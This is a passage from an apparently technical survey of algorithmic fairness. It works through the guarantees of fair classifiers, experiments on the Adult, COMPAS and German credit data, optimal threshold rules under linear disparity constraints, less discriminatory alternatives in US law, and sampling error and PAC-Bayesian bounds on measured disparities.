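So far we have assumed that the distribution of features, groups and labels is known. In practice the algorithm has only an estimate of it, and the main theorem of Celis and colleagues contains two terms for the resulting error. The first, $\kappa$, is twice the largest error in the estimate of any group's rate under any classifier. The second, $d$, is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and estimated probabilities of any event.

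Let $f^\star$ be the most accurate classifier that satisfies a stricter requirement, namely that the lowest group rate is at least $\tau$ times the highest *plus* $\kappa$. The theorem states that the algorithm's classifier $f$ satisfies

$$\Pr[f \neq Y] \le \Pr[f^\star \neq Y] + 2d, \qquad \min_i q_i(f) \ge \tau \max_i q_i(f) - \varepsilon - \kappa.$$

The margin $\kappa$ ensures that $f^\star$ still satisfies the original requirement when we measure it with the estimated distribution. The algorithm therefore finds a classifier at least as accurate as $f^\star$ according to the estimate. The $2d$ arises because each of the two error rates may differ from its true value by up to $d$. Returning to the true group rates reduces the fairness guarantee by another $\kappa$.

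Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.02 about a group's selection rate, so that $\kappa$ is 0.04. If the highest rate is 0.56, with $\tau = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees a lowest rate of only 0.398, a ratio of 0.71. It compares the accuracy with that of a classifier whose lowest rate would have to be 0.488 if its highest were also 0.56, a ratio of 0.87. Even a good estimate leaves a wide range. (The theorem also takes for granted that the algorithm solves every bounded problem exactly, so the difficulty with ties carries over.)

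The experiments used Gaussian naive Bayes as the estimate, a simple model that treats the features as independent within a class and gives each one a normal curve. A normal curve assigns zero probability to any exact value, so if the curves also stand in for the distribution of a whole-number feature such as age in years, $d$ is 1, its maximum, and the guarantee is empty. A user can avoid this extreme by taking the features as they occur in the sample, because the algorithm otherwise needs only each person's chances of being truly positive and of belonging to each pool. The result then depends on how accurate those chances are.

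### The income experiment

The main test compared men with women in the Adult data, which here covered 45,222 people, each labelled by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Celis and colleagues split the data at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They ran the algorithm with a constraint on the statistical rate, with a constraint on the ratio of false discovery rates (the false discovery rate is 1 minus PPV), and with both.

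Celis et al. compared their algorithm with four existing methods. SHIFT, from Hardt and colleagues, adjusts the cut-offs. The other three, from Zafar and co-authors, limit a covariance as a stand-in for the disparity. COV targets selection rates, FPR-COV targets false positive rates, and FNR-COV targets false negative rates. In the table, every column after accuracy shows the lower group rate divided by the higher one.

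| Method | Accuracy | Statistical rate | TPR ratio | False discovery ratio | PPV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, no constraint | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Constraint on statistical rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Constraint on false discovery | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Both constraints | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| COV | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
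| FPR-COV | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| FNR-COV | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| SHIFT | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Constraining the statistical rate raised it from 0.33 to 0.89, the highest of any method, and lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.77. COV came close, with a statistical rate of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.79. The remaining methods are not really comparable here, because Celis and colleagues selected those methods' classifiers by the false discovery ratio rather than the statistical rate.

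The unconstrained classifier already had a false discovery ratio of 0.84, and the constraint raised it only to 0.85. This makes the experiment a weak test of predictive parity, the algorithm's main novelty.

With both constraints, accuracy drops to 0.44, so reversing every decision would have raised it to 0.56. Celis and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of meeting several criteria at once, but their other figures suggest a more specific cause. The ratio of two groups' TPRs and the ratio of their FNRs together determine both TPRs. FPRs and PPVs can be recovered the same way, using the ratios of their complements. Applying this to the published averages gives rough values for the rates, with the lower group's first.

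| Constraint | TPRs | FPRs | PPVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.03, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Statistical rate | 0.66, 0.81 | 0.16, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.91 | 0.13, 0.39 |

Under both constraints, the classifier apparently predicted a high income for almost everyone. That makes the selection rates nearly equal, since both are close to 1. It also raises the false discovery ratio, from 0.46 to 0.70, because most positive predictions are now wrong in both groups. The PPV ratio meanwhile fell from 0.39 to 0.34. Someone who cared about predictive parity would not call this an improvement, and a constraint on the PPV ratio would have judged the classifier very differently from a constraint on the false discovery ratio. (These values are approximate, especially in the last row, where the results varied a lot between splits.)

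Under the statistical rate constraint, the TPR ratio fell only from 0.86 to 0.81, but the second table shows that the gap between the groups' TPRs roughly doubled, from 0.07 to 0.15. The groups may also have switched order, which a ratio of the lowest TPR to the highest cannot show.

The two most accurate methods, FPR-COV and FNR-COV, reached an accuracy of 0.85, while the new algorithm reached 0.83 even without any constraint. Part of its disadvantage therefore comes from naive Bayes rather than from the fairness constraints, and Celis and colleagues expected a better-fitting estimate to help. They also report that constraining either metric alone made the groups' accuracies significantly more equal than other methods did, with a ratio of about 0.9. But FPR-COV and FNR-COV both had a ratio of 0.88, so the advantage over them is slight.

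### Credit and reoffending data

On the German credit data, which covers about 1,000 people compared by gender, the algorithm reached a false discovery ratio of about 0.99. The best of the other methods reached about 0.85, with no visible difference in accuracy. The algorithm met or nearly met every target that Celis and colleagues set. But the test sets had only about 300 people, so a few decisions could change these ratios noticeably.

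On the COMPAS data the algorithm did worse. Its false discovery ratio never rose much above 0.80, whereas SHIFT, which was not designed for this metric, reached 0.98. (In the chart's caption, the new algorithm has the better ratio, which contradicts the text.) Celis and colleagues think that the normal curves fit these data poorly. If so, the term $\kappa$ allows for this loss of fairness, but users cannot rely on the target ratio without checking it on separate data.

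### A later comparison

Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 tests, described earlier, included the algorithm and limited the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV to 0.05. The methods adjusted the output of a neural network, so a poor fit of normal curves can't explain the results this time.

On COMPAS, the algorithm's average gaps were between 0.04 and 0.06, but its accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.61 for their own method and 0.68 without constraints. The gaps also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.19. Since a gap can't be negative, that much spread around an average of 0.05 means most runs had almost no gap and a few had a very large one. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm usually gave nearly everyone the same prediction, which makes the selection rates, TPRs and FPRs equal and is right about half the time on these data.

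All four limits still count as met under the two-standard-deviation rule that Jiang and Dobriban use. The method's results vary so much that an average selection gap of 0.39 would also have passed.

On the American Community Survey income data, with men and women as the groups, the algorithm failed in the opposite way. It kept the full accuracy of 0.79 and reduced the TPR and FPR gaps to 0.03, but the selection rate and PPV gaps were both 0.11. The PPV gap had been only 0.05 before the adjustment. Their own method met all four limits with an accuracy of 0.75. They report no results for the algorithm with five racial groups.

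The comparison has a weakness, since Jiang and Dobriban wrote their own implementation and used the algorithm's ratio version. The 2019 paper also describes a version for differences, which would have matched the task better. Instead, they tried ten values of $\tau$ with the ratio version and checked afterwards whether the gaps were small enough. Still, they identify a problem that would affect any version. The theory describes the best rule for a known population, but the multipliers and each person's chance of being positive must be estimated from a sample, and this estimation was very sensitive to noise in their experiments.

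## The most accurate classifier under a linear constraint

If a lender knew every applicant's true chance of repaying, it would only have to decide whom to accept. Zeng and colleagues derived the most accurate rule for doing this under a limit on any linear disparity. The rule contains one unknown number, which a simple search can find. This number also measures how much accuracy the lender gives up for each further reduction in disparity.

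### Why one number is enough

A person with features $x$ in group $a$ is truly positive with probability $\eta_a(x)$, so accepting them is correct with probability $\eta_a(x)$ and rejecting them is correct with probability $1-\eta_a(x)$. Accepting them instead of rejecting them therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by $2\eta_a(x)-1$. It also changes the disparity by $w(x,a)$, the weight function's value for that person. Neither effect depends on whom else the lender accepts. The lender therefore has a budgeting problem, which is to maximize accuracy within a limit on disparity.

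Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a problem of this form in 1933. A statistical test should detect as many real effects as possible while keeping false alarms below a limit, and the best test flags the observations that offer the most detection per unit of false alarm. Zeng and colleagues put accuracy in the place of detection and disparity in the place of false alarms. The best classifier then accepts a person if $2\eta_a(x)-1 > t\,w(x,a)$, or equivalently if

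$$\eta_a(x) > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2}\,w(x,a).$$

The number $t$ sets how much weight disparity gets relative to accuracy. When $t$ is 0, the lender accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay. A positive $t$ raises the probability of repayment required of people whose acceptance would widen the gap and lowers it for people whose acceptance would narrow the gap.

The proof takes a few lines. Call the rule $f_t$, and let $t$ be positive. Since $f_t$ accepts exactly the people for whom $2\eta-1-tw$ is positive, no classifier achieves a higher value of accuracy minus $t$ times disparity. Now take any classifier $f$ whose disparity is no larger than that of $f_t$. Then

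$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) \le \mathrm{Acc}(f_t) - t\left[\mathrm{Dis}(f_t)-\mathrm{Dis}(f)\right] \le \mathrm{Acc}(f_t).$$

It remains to choose $t$. Zeng and colleagues prove that the disparity of $f_t$ never rises as $t$ increases, and that the error rate never falls as $t$ moves away from 0 in either direction. The lender should therefore use the value closest to 0 that brings the disparity within the limit, which it can find by repeatedly halving an interval. (If many people sit exactly on the boundary, the lender must also randomize among them.)

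Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, had derived this form of classifier for selection rates and TPRs by treating each decision as a guess about the person's group. If we guess that everyone the lender accepts is in group A and everyone it rejects is in group B, we are wrong about 44% of group A and 32% of group B, an average of 38%. This average is always half of (1 − selection gap), so under demographic parity it is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. Limiting the gap therefore adds a second prediction problem, guessing the person's group, in which the lender must keep the average error high. Zeng and colleagues added explicit thresholds for a chosen limit and extended the result to other linear disparities.

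### Thresholds for the two groups

Let the disparity be group A's rate minus group B's. For selection rates, the weight is $1/p_A$ in group A and $-1/p_B$ in group B, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population. Putting these into the general rule gives one threshold per group:

$$\text{A: } \eta > \frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_A}, \qquad \text{B: } \eta > \frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_B}.$$

The smaller group's threshold moves further, because each decision has a larger effect on a small group's rate.

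For equal opportunity, the weight in group A is $\eta/p_{A,1}$, where $p_{A,1}$ is the share of the population that is in group A and truly positive. The rule becomes $2\eta - 1 > t\eta/p_{A,1}$. Collecting the terms in $\eta$ gives group A's threshold, and group B's follows in the same way with the sign reversed:

$$\text{A: } \eta > \frac{p_{A,1}}{2p_{A,1}-t}, \qquad \text{B: } \eta > \frac{p_{B,1}}{2p_{B,1}+t}.$$

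The original paper's list of thresholds (Corollary 4.3) contains a slip. Its first formula, for demographic parity, has $t/p_a$ where the general rule gives $t/(2p_a)$. The definition of $t$ just below it has the correct factor, so combining the two moves the thresholds twice as far as it should.

### An example with evenly spread chances

Suppose groups A and B are the same size. In group A, the applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, and in group B between 0% and 60%. The base rates are then 0.60 and 0.30, the same as in the earlier lending example.

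With no constraint, both thresholds are 0.5. The lender accepts $(1-0.5)/0.8 = 0.625$ of group A and $(0.6-0.5)/0.6 = 0.167$ of group B, a gap of 0.458. It misclassifies 28.5% of applicants, and no classifier that uses only these chances can do better.

Under demographic parity, the thresholds are $0.5+t$ and $0.5-t$, since each group is half of the population. The selection rates are equal when

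$$\frac{0.5-t}{0.8} = \frac{0.1+t}{0.6},$$

which gives $t = 0.157$. The thresholds are therefore 0.657 and 0.343, and the lender accepts 0.429 of each group. Its error rate rises to 32.1%.

The table adds three other constraints. The four-fifths rule is also a linear constraint, with weights of 1.6 in group A and −2 in group B.

| Constraint | Thresholds (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | TPRs (A, B) | Error |
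|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.625, 0.167 | 0.78, 0.31 | 28.5% |
| Half the selection gap | 0.579, 0.421 | 0.527, 0.298 | 0.69, 0.51 | 29.4% |
| Four-fifths rule | 0.608, 0.365 | 0.490, 0.392 | 0.66, 0.63 | 30.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.621, 0.360 | 0.474, 0.400 | 0.64, 0.64 | 31.1% |
| Demographic parity | 0.657, 0.343 | 0.429, 0.429 | 0.59, 0.67 | 32.1% |

In this population, equal opportunity also satisfies the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.84. Demographic parity goes further than equal opportunity, giving good applicants in group A a lower chance of a loan than those in group B.

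### What each further reduction costs

Demographic parity lowers the lender's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but halving the gap in acceptance rates lowers it by only 0.9 points. The first applicants whose decisions change have close to a 50% chance of repaying, so accepting or rejecting them barely affects accuracy. As the thresholds move further apart, the lender has to reject group A applicants with higher chances of repaying and accept group B applicants with lower chances. At parity, it rejects group A applicants with up to a 65.7% chance of repaying.

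In the example, the gap falls in proportion to $t$, while the extra error grows with $t^2$. The lowest error rate for a permitted gap $\delta$ is

$$T(\delta) = 0.285 + 0.171\,(0.458-\delta)^2,$$

a curve that gets steeper as $\delta$ approaches zero.

Other populations give other formulas, but for a linear disparity the curve is always convex, meaning that each further reduction costs at least as much accuracy as the one before. Zeng and colleagues bound the cost of tightening the limit from $\delta_2$ to a smaller $\delta_1$:

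$$t(\delta_2)\,(\delta_2-\delta_1) \;\le\; T(\delta_1)-T(\delta_2) \;\le\; t(\delta_1)\,(\delta_2-\delta_1).$$

Here $t(\delta)$ is the value of $t$ that the limit $\delta$ requires. The bounds imply that $t$ is the slope of the curve, so the curve gets steeper as the limit tightens, because a tighter limit requires a larger $t$. In the example, $t$ is 0.157 at parity, so removing the last 0.01 of the gap adds about 1.6 errors per 1,000 applicants.

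Suppose the lender has the best classifier for a gap of 0.4 and the best one for a gap of 0.2, and tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which to use. The mixture's gap and error rate are the averages of the two classifiers' values. The best classifier for a gap of 0.3 must do at least as well as the mixture, which also shows that the curve can't bulge above the straight line between the two points. This argument fails for predictive parity because a mixture's PPV is not the average of its members' PPVs.

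Zeng and colleagues also checked the curve by simulation, using a population whose best classifiers they could calculate. With permitted TPR gaps of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the best possible accuracies were 75.7%, 75.3%, 74.5% and 73.1%, so accuracy fell by 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.4 points. Logistic regression trained on 10,000 simulated people came within 0.1 points of these accuracies. When they required a gap of zero, the gap on 5,000 new people averaged 0.017. The simulation favors the method, because logistic regression can represent the ideal rule in this population.

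The simplest way for a lender to reach the thresholds is to train an ordinary model and then apply a different cut-off to each group. Another is to change the penalties for errors during training. If the penalty in group A is 0.657 for accepting a bad applicant and 0.343 for rejecting a good one, an accurate learner will put A's cut-off at 0.657 by itself. The reweighting example in the reductions method came close to this, with weights of 1.3 and 0.7 that correspond to a cut-off of 0.65. Resampling the data to change the proportions of good and bad applicants in group A has the same effect. Zeng and colleagues prove that all three methods lead to the same optimal classifier if the lender knows the population distribution.

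Changing the cut-offs after training lets the lender set a new limit without retraining, but the results depend on the model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) shows that this method works best when many people lie close to the boundary of the fairest classifier. When the lender relaxes the limit slightly, the decisions next to that boundary change back first, and these are the ones that reduced accuracy the most. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train a network to place people near the boundary. On real data, this gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than adjusting the cut-offs of an ordinary network, and one competitive with methods that retrain for every new limit.

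### When the classifier may not see the group

A classifier with group-wise thresholds explicitly treats people differently because of their group. In the example, an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying gets a loan in group B but not in group A. For about 41% of all applicants, the chance of repaying falls between the two thresholds, so they would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group.

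In US law, this could count as disparate treatment. That doctrine covers decision-makers who discriminate intentionally or explicitly take a protected characteristic into account, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains. A lender that adopts the thresholds to avoid one kind of liability could therefore incur another. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025), legal scholars disagree about how far a developer may use protected characteristics to reduce disparities.

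The general rule still holds if the lender may use the group in training but not when deciding. Only the weight function changes. Let $g_A(x)$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ is in group A. For selection rates, the weight becomes

$$w(x) = \frac{g_A(x)}{p_A} - \frac{1-g_A(x)}{p_B},$$

and the lender compares this with the chance of repaying given the features alone. The threshold now varies with how much a person resembles the members of group A. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, describe the adjustment as a "fairness cost" that depends on the predicted group.

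The most accurate classifier under a linear constraint can make strange decisions. Suppose that in our example the features reveal each applicant's chance of repaying, but nothing about their group beyond what that chance implies. Everyone with a chance above 60% is in group A, everyone below 20% is in group B, and applicants in between could be in either. Solving for demographic parity gives $t = 0.364$, with thresholds of 0.864 for applicants above 60%, 0.448 for those in between and 0.136 for those below 20%. The lender then behaves as follows.

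| Chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below 13.6% | Reject |
| 13.6% to 20% | Accept |
| 20% to 44.8% | Reject |
| 44.8% to 60% | Accept |
| 60% to 86.4% | Reject |
| Above 86.4% | Accept |

The lender uses an applicant's chance of repaying as a clue to their group, so it turns down an applicant with an 80% chance and lends to one with a 15% chance. It accepts 36% of each group. Its error rate is 40.1%, the lowest that any blind classifier satisfying demographic parity can achieve here, compared with 32.1% when the lender could see the group.

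The example is extreme, and most lenders would relax the constraint before adopting such a rule. The better the other features predict the group, the closer the blind classifier comes to the group-aware one, and if they predict it perfectly, the two are the same. A ban on using the group therefore reduces accuracy most when the other features predict it poorly. When they predict it well, the ban seems to do little except make the different treatment less visible.

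### More than two classes

Some decisions have more than two outcomes, such as a choice among several risk categories. Xian and Zhao handled this case by solving a linear program. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, later derived the form of the best classifier without assuming that ties are rare. It gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. For demographic parity, the score of class $i$ is

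$$\eta_i(x) + \sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1-\frac{g_a(x)}{p_a}\right),$$

where $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that the person belongs to class $i$, $g_a(x)$ is the probability that they are in group $a$, and the numbers $\lambda_{i,a}$ play the role of $t$. If a person's features say nothing about their group, then $g_a(x)=p_a$, the brackets are zero, and the classifier simply picks the most likely class. The formula does not use the group itself, so it applies to blind classifiers.

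When several classes share the highest score, the best classifier may have to choose among them at random, and the formula does not give the probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small reward for randomness to the objective. Each class then gets a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the size of the reward. With two classes that score 0.50 and 0.45, the first gets a probability of 99% if $\tau$ is 0.01 but only 62% if $\tau$ is 0.1. The smoother formula is easier to fit to data, but a large $\tau$ would make the choice much more random in many clear-cut cases.

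### Estimating the best possible trade-off

A developer whose fair classifier has a 35% error rate may want to know whether a better one exists. Without a fairness constraint, the best decision about a person with a chance $\eta$ of being positive is wrong with probability $\eta$ or $1-\eta$, whichever is smaller, and averaging that smaller number over a sample estimates the lowest possible error rate. Sharma and colleagues extended this method to limits on the selection and TPR gaps. They used half of the sample to estimate the group shares, which determine the thresholds for any given $t$, and the other half to estimate the error rate and the gap that those thresholds produce. Repeating this for different values of $t$ traces the whole curve of error rate against gap.

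For selection rates, the search never needs to try values of $t$ above the share of the larger group. In our example that limit is 0.5, where the threshold reaches 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so the lender would reject all of group A and accept all of group B.

Thresholds are harder to estimate for small groups because they depend on $1/p_a$. Sharma and colleagues give a sample size that is large enough even in the worst case. For estimating a threshold to within 0.01 with 95% confidence when $t = 0.157$, it is about 8,700 people if the group is half of the population, but 5.4 million if it is a tenth. Far fewer people would usually be enough.

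Sharma and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with known probabilities, on images that several people had labeled, and on the Adult income data, where logistic regression supplied the probabilities. The estimated curve lay below the error rates of the reductions method and two newer methods, and it varied the least between runs. Under demographic parity, the reported errors of a fourth method were sometimes lower than the curve. They attribute this to the fourth method optimizing a quantity other than the best achievable trade-off.

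The simulated data give the strongest support, since the true probabilities are known there. On the Adult data, the curve's accuracy depends on the logistic regression. An overconfident model would make the estimated minimum error too low. For example, if it gave everyone a 95% chance of a high income when the true chance was 80%, the estimate would be 5% instead of 20%. A gap between a classifier and the curve could then come from the model's overconfidence rather than a fault in the classifier. The curve also applies only to the features that the model used, so a classifier with more informative features could have a lower error.

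### How fair an equally accurate model can be

The trade-off curve also shows how small the disparity can be if the lender will give up only a little accuracy. In the uniform example, an extra error of $\epsilon$ reduces the selection gap by $\sqrt{\epsilon/0.171}$. Giving up one percentage point of accuracy therefore cuts the gap from 0.458 to 0.217, and giving up a tenth of a point cuts it to 0.382.

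Researchers call the set of models with nearly the same accuracy the Rashomon set. Dai and colleagues studied the largest possible version of this set by treating any list of yes-or-no decisions about $N$ people as a model, which gives $2^N$ candidate models. They describe each model by which of the most accurate model's decisions it reverses. Reversing the decision about person $i$ adds $|2\eta_i-1|$ errors on average. A model belongs to the set if its reversals add at most $N\epsilon$ errors in total.

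Finding the fairest model in the set is a knapsack problem. Each reversal adds some error and removes some disparity, and the task is to remove as much disparity as possible without exceeding the error limit. This is easy for selection rates, though knapsack problems can be very hard in general, because every useful reversal in the same group removes the same amount of disparity. The fairest model therefore starts with the reversals that add the least error in each group, which amounts to moving the group's threshold. A computer can do this almost as fast as it can sort the list of people. For TPRs and FPRs, where the disparity removed differs from person to person, a similar method comes within about $1/N$ of the smallest possible disparity.

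In the earlier lending example, 16 rejected applicants in group B each had a 37.5% chance of repaying, so accepting one adds 0.25 errors on average. Assuming no other reversal adds fewer errors, a tolerance of 1% over 200 applicants allows two extra errors, enough to accept eight more applicants. The selection gap then falls from 0.24 to 0.16. But those 16 applicants had identical features, so an ordinary classifier would have to accept all of them or none. This largest set therefore includes some models that are only lists of decisions, rather than rules based on applicants' features.

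Additivity also gives the *average* disparity in the set, without listing any models. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it is enough to know how often each person's decision differs from the most accurate model's. For large $N$, Dai and colleagues proved that this share is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{C|2\eta_i-1|}},$$

where $C$ depends on the tolerance and on how certain the predictions are overall. If the values of $|2\eta_i-1|$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 2%, $C$ is about 6.4. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying then gets the opposite decision in half of the models, someone with a 37.5% chance in about 17%, and someone with a 25% chance in about 4%.

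### Results on three data sets

Dai and colleagues applied this to credit data from Germany (1,000 people), the Adult income data (46,443) and health data (184,308). They compared women with men in the credit and income data, and people over 60 with younger people in the health data. They estimated each person's $\eta$ with logistic regression, and a second type of model gave similar results.

| | German credit | Adult | Health |
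|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss that allows a selection gap of zero | under 0.5 points | just over 2 points | under 0.5 points |
| Decisions reversed in the average model, at 2% tolerance | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Models drawn at random from the set were much less fair than the fairest one, so a company that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find a fair model by luck. Drawing many models and keeping the fairest gave mixed results. On the German data with a tolerance of 2%, the fairest of 40 random draws was expected to cut the selection gap by 46%. On the health data, random draws from the full set helped little, though draws from the linear models did better.

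The small accuracy losses in the table are best cases, because the search could reverse any individual decision and use the person's group to choose which ones to reverse. A company, however, has to find a model it can train and defend. Sampling many models and using group membership only to compare them afterwards is legally safer, but it gives up part of the gain.

The reversals also affect women more than men. On the German data, the model that eliminated the selection gap with a tolerance of 0.4% reversed the decisions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, while random models reversed 6.2% and 5.1%. Women are the smaller group in these data, so each reversal for a woman changes her group's rate more. Most of the women whose decisions changed presumably benefited, but women's outcomes also depended more on which of several equally good models the lender happened to choose.

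### Less discriminatory alternatives

This research matters for the last step of a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff offers an alternative that works equally well with less disparity. Emily Black, who co-wrote the 2025 study, and others had argued that companies should have to search for such alternatives before deploying a model. Dai and colleagues' findings support this argument, since they suggest that a deliberate search can find much fairer models than chance does.

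How much it can find depends on what "equally well" means. If a lender already had the most accurate classifier possible, any change that narrowed the gap would reduce accuracy, unless it affected only people with exactly a 50% chance of repaying. Under a strict reading such as the Office of Legal Counsel's, which does not count less effective alternatives, a plaintiff could therefore win only if the lender's model was less accurate than the best possible one. Real models usually are, so there is often a way to narrow the gap without losing accuracy. The German and health results suggest that the disparity could shrink a great deal if courts allowed accuracy to fall by even half a percentage point.

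Equal accuracy is also hard to establish in court. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that accepts every past applicant with a positive label, rejects all other past applicants, and accepts everyone who applied after the model went into use. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, yet no lender could use it. Developers normally detect such rules by testing a model on data not used to build it, but by the time of a trial the plaintiff may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work. Courts would also have to ask whether the alternative is reasonable, for instance whether it is much more complicated than the original.

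*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the uncertainty with a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under its demanding definition, the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. Moving the thresholds in the uniform example would not qualify, because it raises the error rate in both groups.

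A company might reply that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding a classifier with less disparity at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dai and colleagues explain that the proof relates this search to picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Their own fast method avoids the difficulty because it can reverse each decision separately. The method no longer works if a rule has to treat identical applicants alike, because the rule can then only accept or reject them in blocks of different sizes. Randomized decisions make the problem easy again because the rule can accept part of a block.

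Laufer and colleagues do not think the hardness excuses companies from searching. They call the hardness "weak" because a search can come close to the best classifier in reasonable time, even when finding the exact optimum would take too long. They also tried simply generating many models of the same type at random. In some cases this reduced disparity on new data, occasionally with no loss of usefulness.

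## Estimating disparities from samples and uncertain group labels

The lender's selection gap of 0.24 comes from 200 applicants, and the next 200 would give a somewhat different gap. This sampling error is easy to calculate for a linear metric if we know everyone's group. Often we don't, and have to guess it from names and addresses.

### Sampling error

Each group's rate is the accepted share $q$ of a pool of $m$ people. If the pools are random samples, the gap's standard error, roughly its typical distance from the true gap, is

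$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A(1-q_A)}{m_A} + \frac{q_B(1-q_B)}{m_B}}.$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap contains the true gap about 95% of the time. For the selection gap, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44/100 + 0.32 \times 0.68/100} = 0.068$, so the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.37. The TPR gap of 0.20 is estimated from only the applicants who would repay, 60 in one group and 30 in the other, so its standard error rises to 0.103 and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.40. The data are therefore about as consistent with equal TPRs as with a gap of 0.40.

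Estimating the TPR takes more data because only truly positive people count towards it. Group B has 30 such people, and they account for three-quarters of the variance. To get within 0.05 of the true gap, the lender would need about 710 applicants per group for selection rates and about 1,640 for TPRs, even with complete and correct repayment records.

The interval for the ratio of selection rates, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.41 to just under 0.80, so the evidence that the lender fails the four-fifths rule is weaker than a ratio of 0.57 suggests. If a report drops the sign of a gap, chance alone makes the average gap positive. With pools of 60 and 30, a lender with equal true TPRs would show an average absolute gap of about 0.08.

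### Guarantees computed from training data

The formula assumes that the applicants' data was not used to build the classifier. A classifier trained to equalize two rates will usually look fairer on its training data than on new people. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on a classifier's disparity in the whole population that account for this. The bounds are computed from the training data and hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with the last measured as a weighted average of the TPR and FPR gaps.

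In the PAC-Bayesian approach (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the designer fixes a probability distribution over classifiers before seeing the data, and training replaces it with another. The further training moves the distribution, the more it may have fitted chance patterns, and the weaker the guarantee. In an older bound by Luca Oneto and co-authors, each group adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(4\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

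to the measured disparity. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution moved, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $m$ is again the size of the pool. With $\delta = 0.05$ and no movement at all, the lender would have to add 0.37 to its selection gap and 0.55 to its TPR gap, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless for 200 applicants. Bastian and colleagues tightened the bound by computing an upper limit for one group's rate and a lower limit for the other's, then subtracting.

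That result applies to a classifier drawn at random for each decision. Since opposite gaps cancel out in a random mixture, a guarantee for the mixture implies little about any fixed rule. They therefore extended the result to a fixed weighted vote among simple rules. Standard theory caps the vote's error rate at twice the random classifier's, but bounding the gap between groups also requires a lower limit on the vote's error rate. They obtained both limits by bounding how often the random classifier errs on cases the vote gets right and on cases the vote gets wrong.

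Their training algorithm minimizes the guaranteed limits directly. The table compares the limits for the fixed vote with the disparities on test data, with men and women as the groups.

| Data | People | Selection gap: limit, test | Equalized odds: limit, test | TPR gap: limit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 0.24, 0.15 | 0.26, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.09 |
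| German credit | 1,000 | 0.10, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.08, 0.03 |
| Medical visits | 15,839 | 0.40, 0.04 | 0.39, 0.03 | 0.35, 0.02 |

The limit on the selection gap is close to the measured gap for the Adult data but about nine times the measured gap for the medical data. Bastian and colleagues think their method did worse on the medical data because those data have the most features. On the German data, the classifier was wrong 29.4% of the time, and accepting everyone would have been wrong 30% of the time. Accepting nearly everyone keeps both the gap and its sampling error small, which may explain why the German result looks strong for only 1,000 people. The random classifier chosen for its selection-gap guarantee on COMPAS had a test gap of only 0.02, but it was wrong 49% of the time.

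### Inferring the group from name and address

The guarantees assume that each person's recorded group is correct, but often no group is recorded. US rules generally bar creditors from collecting data on race for loans other than mortgages, even though the rules also prohibit racial discrimination, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. LinkedIn has race data, from a voluntary survey, for only about 6% of its US members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*.

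A common remedy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates probabilities from census tables:

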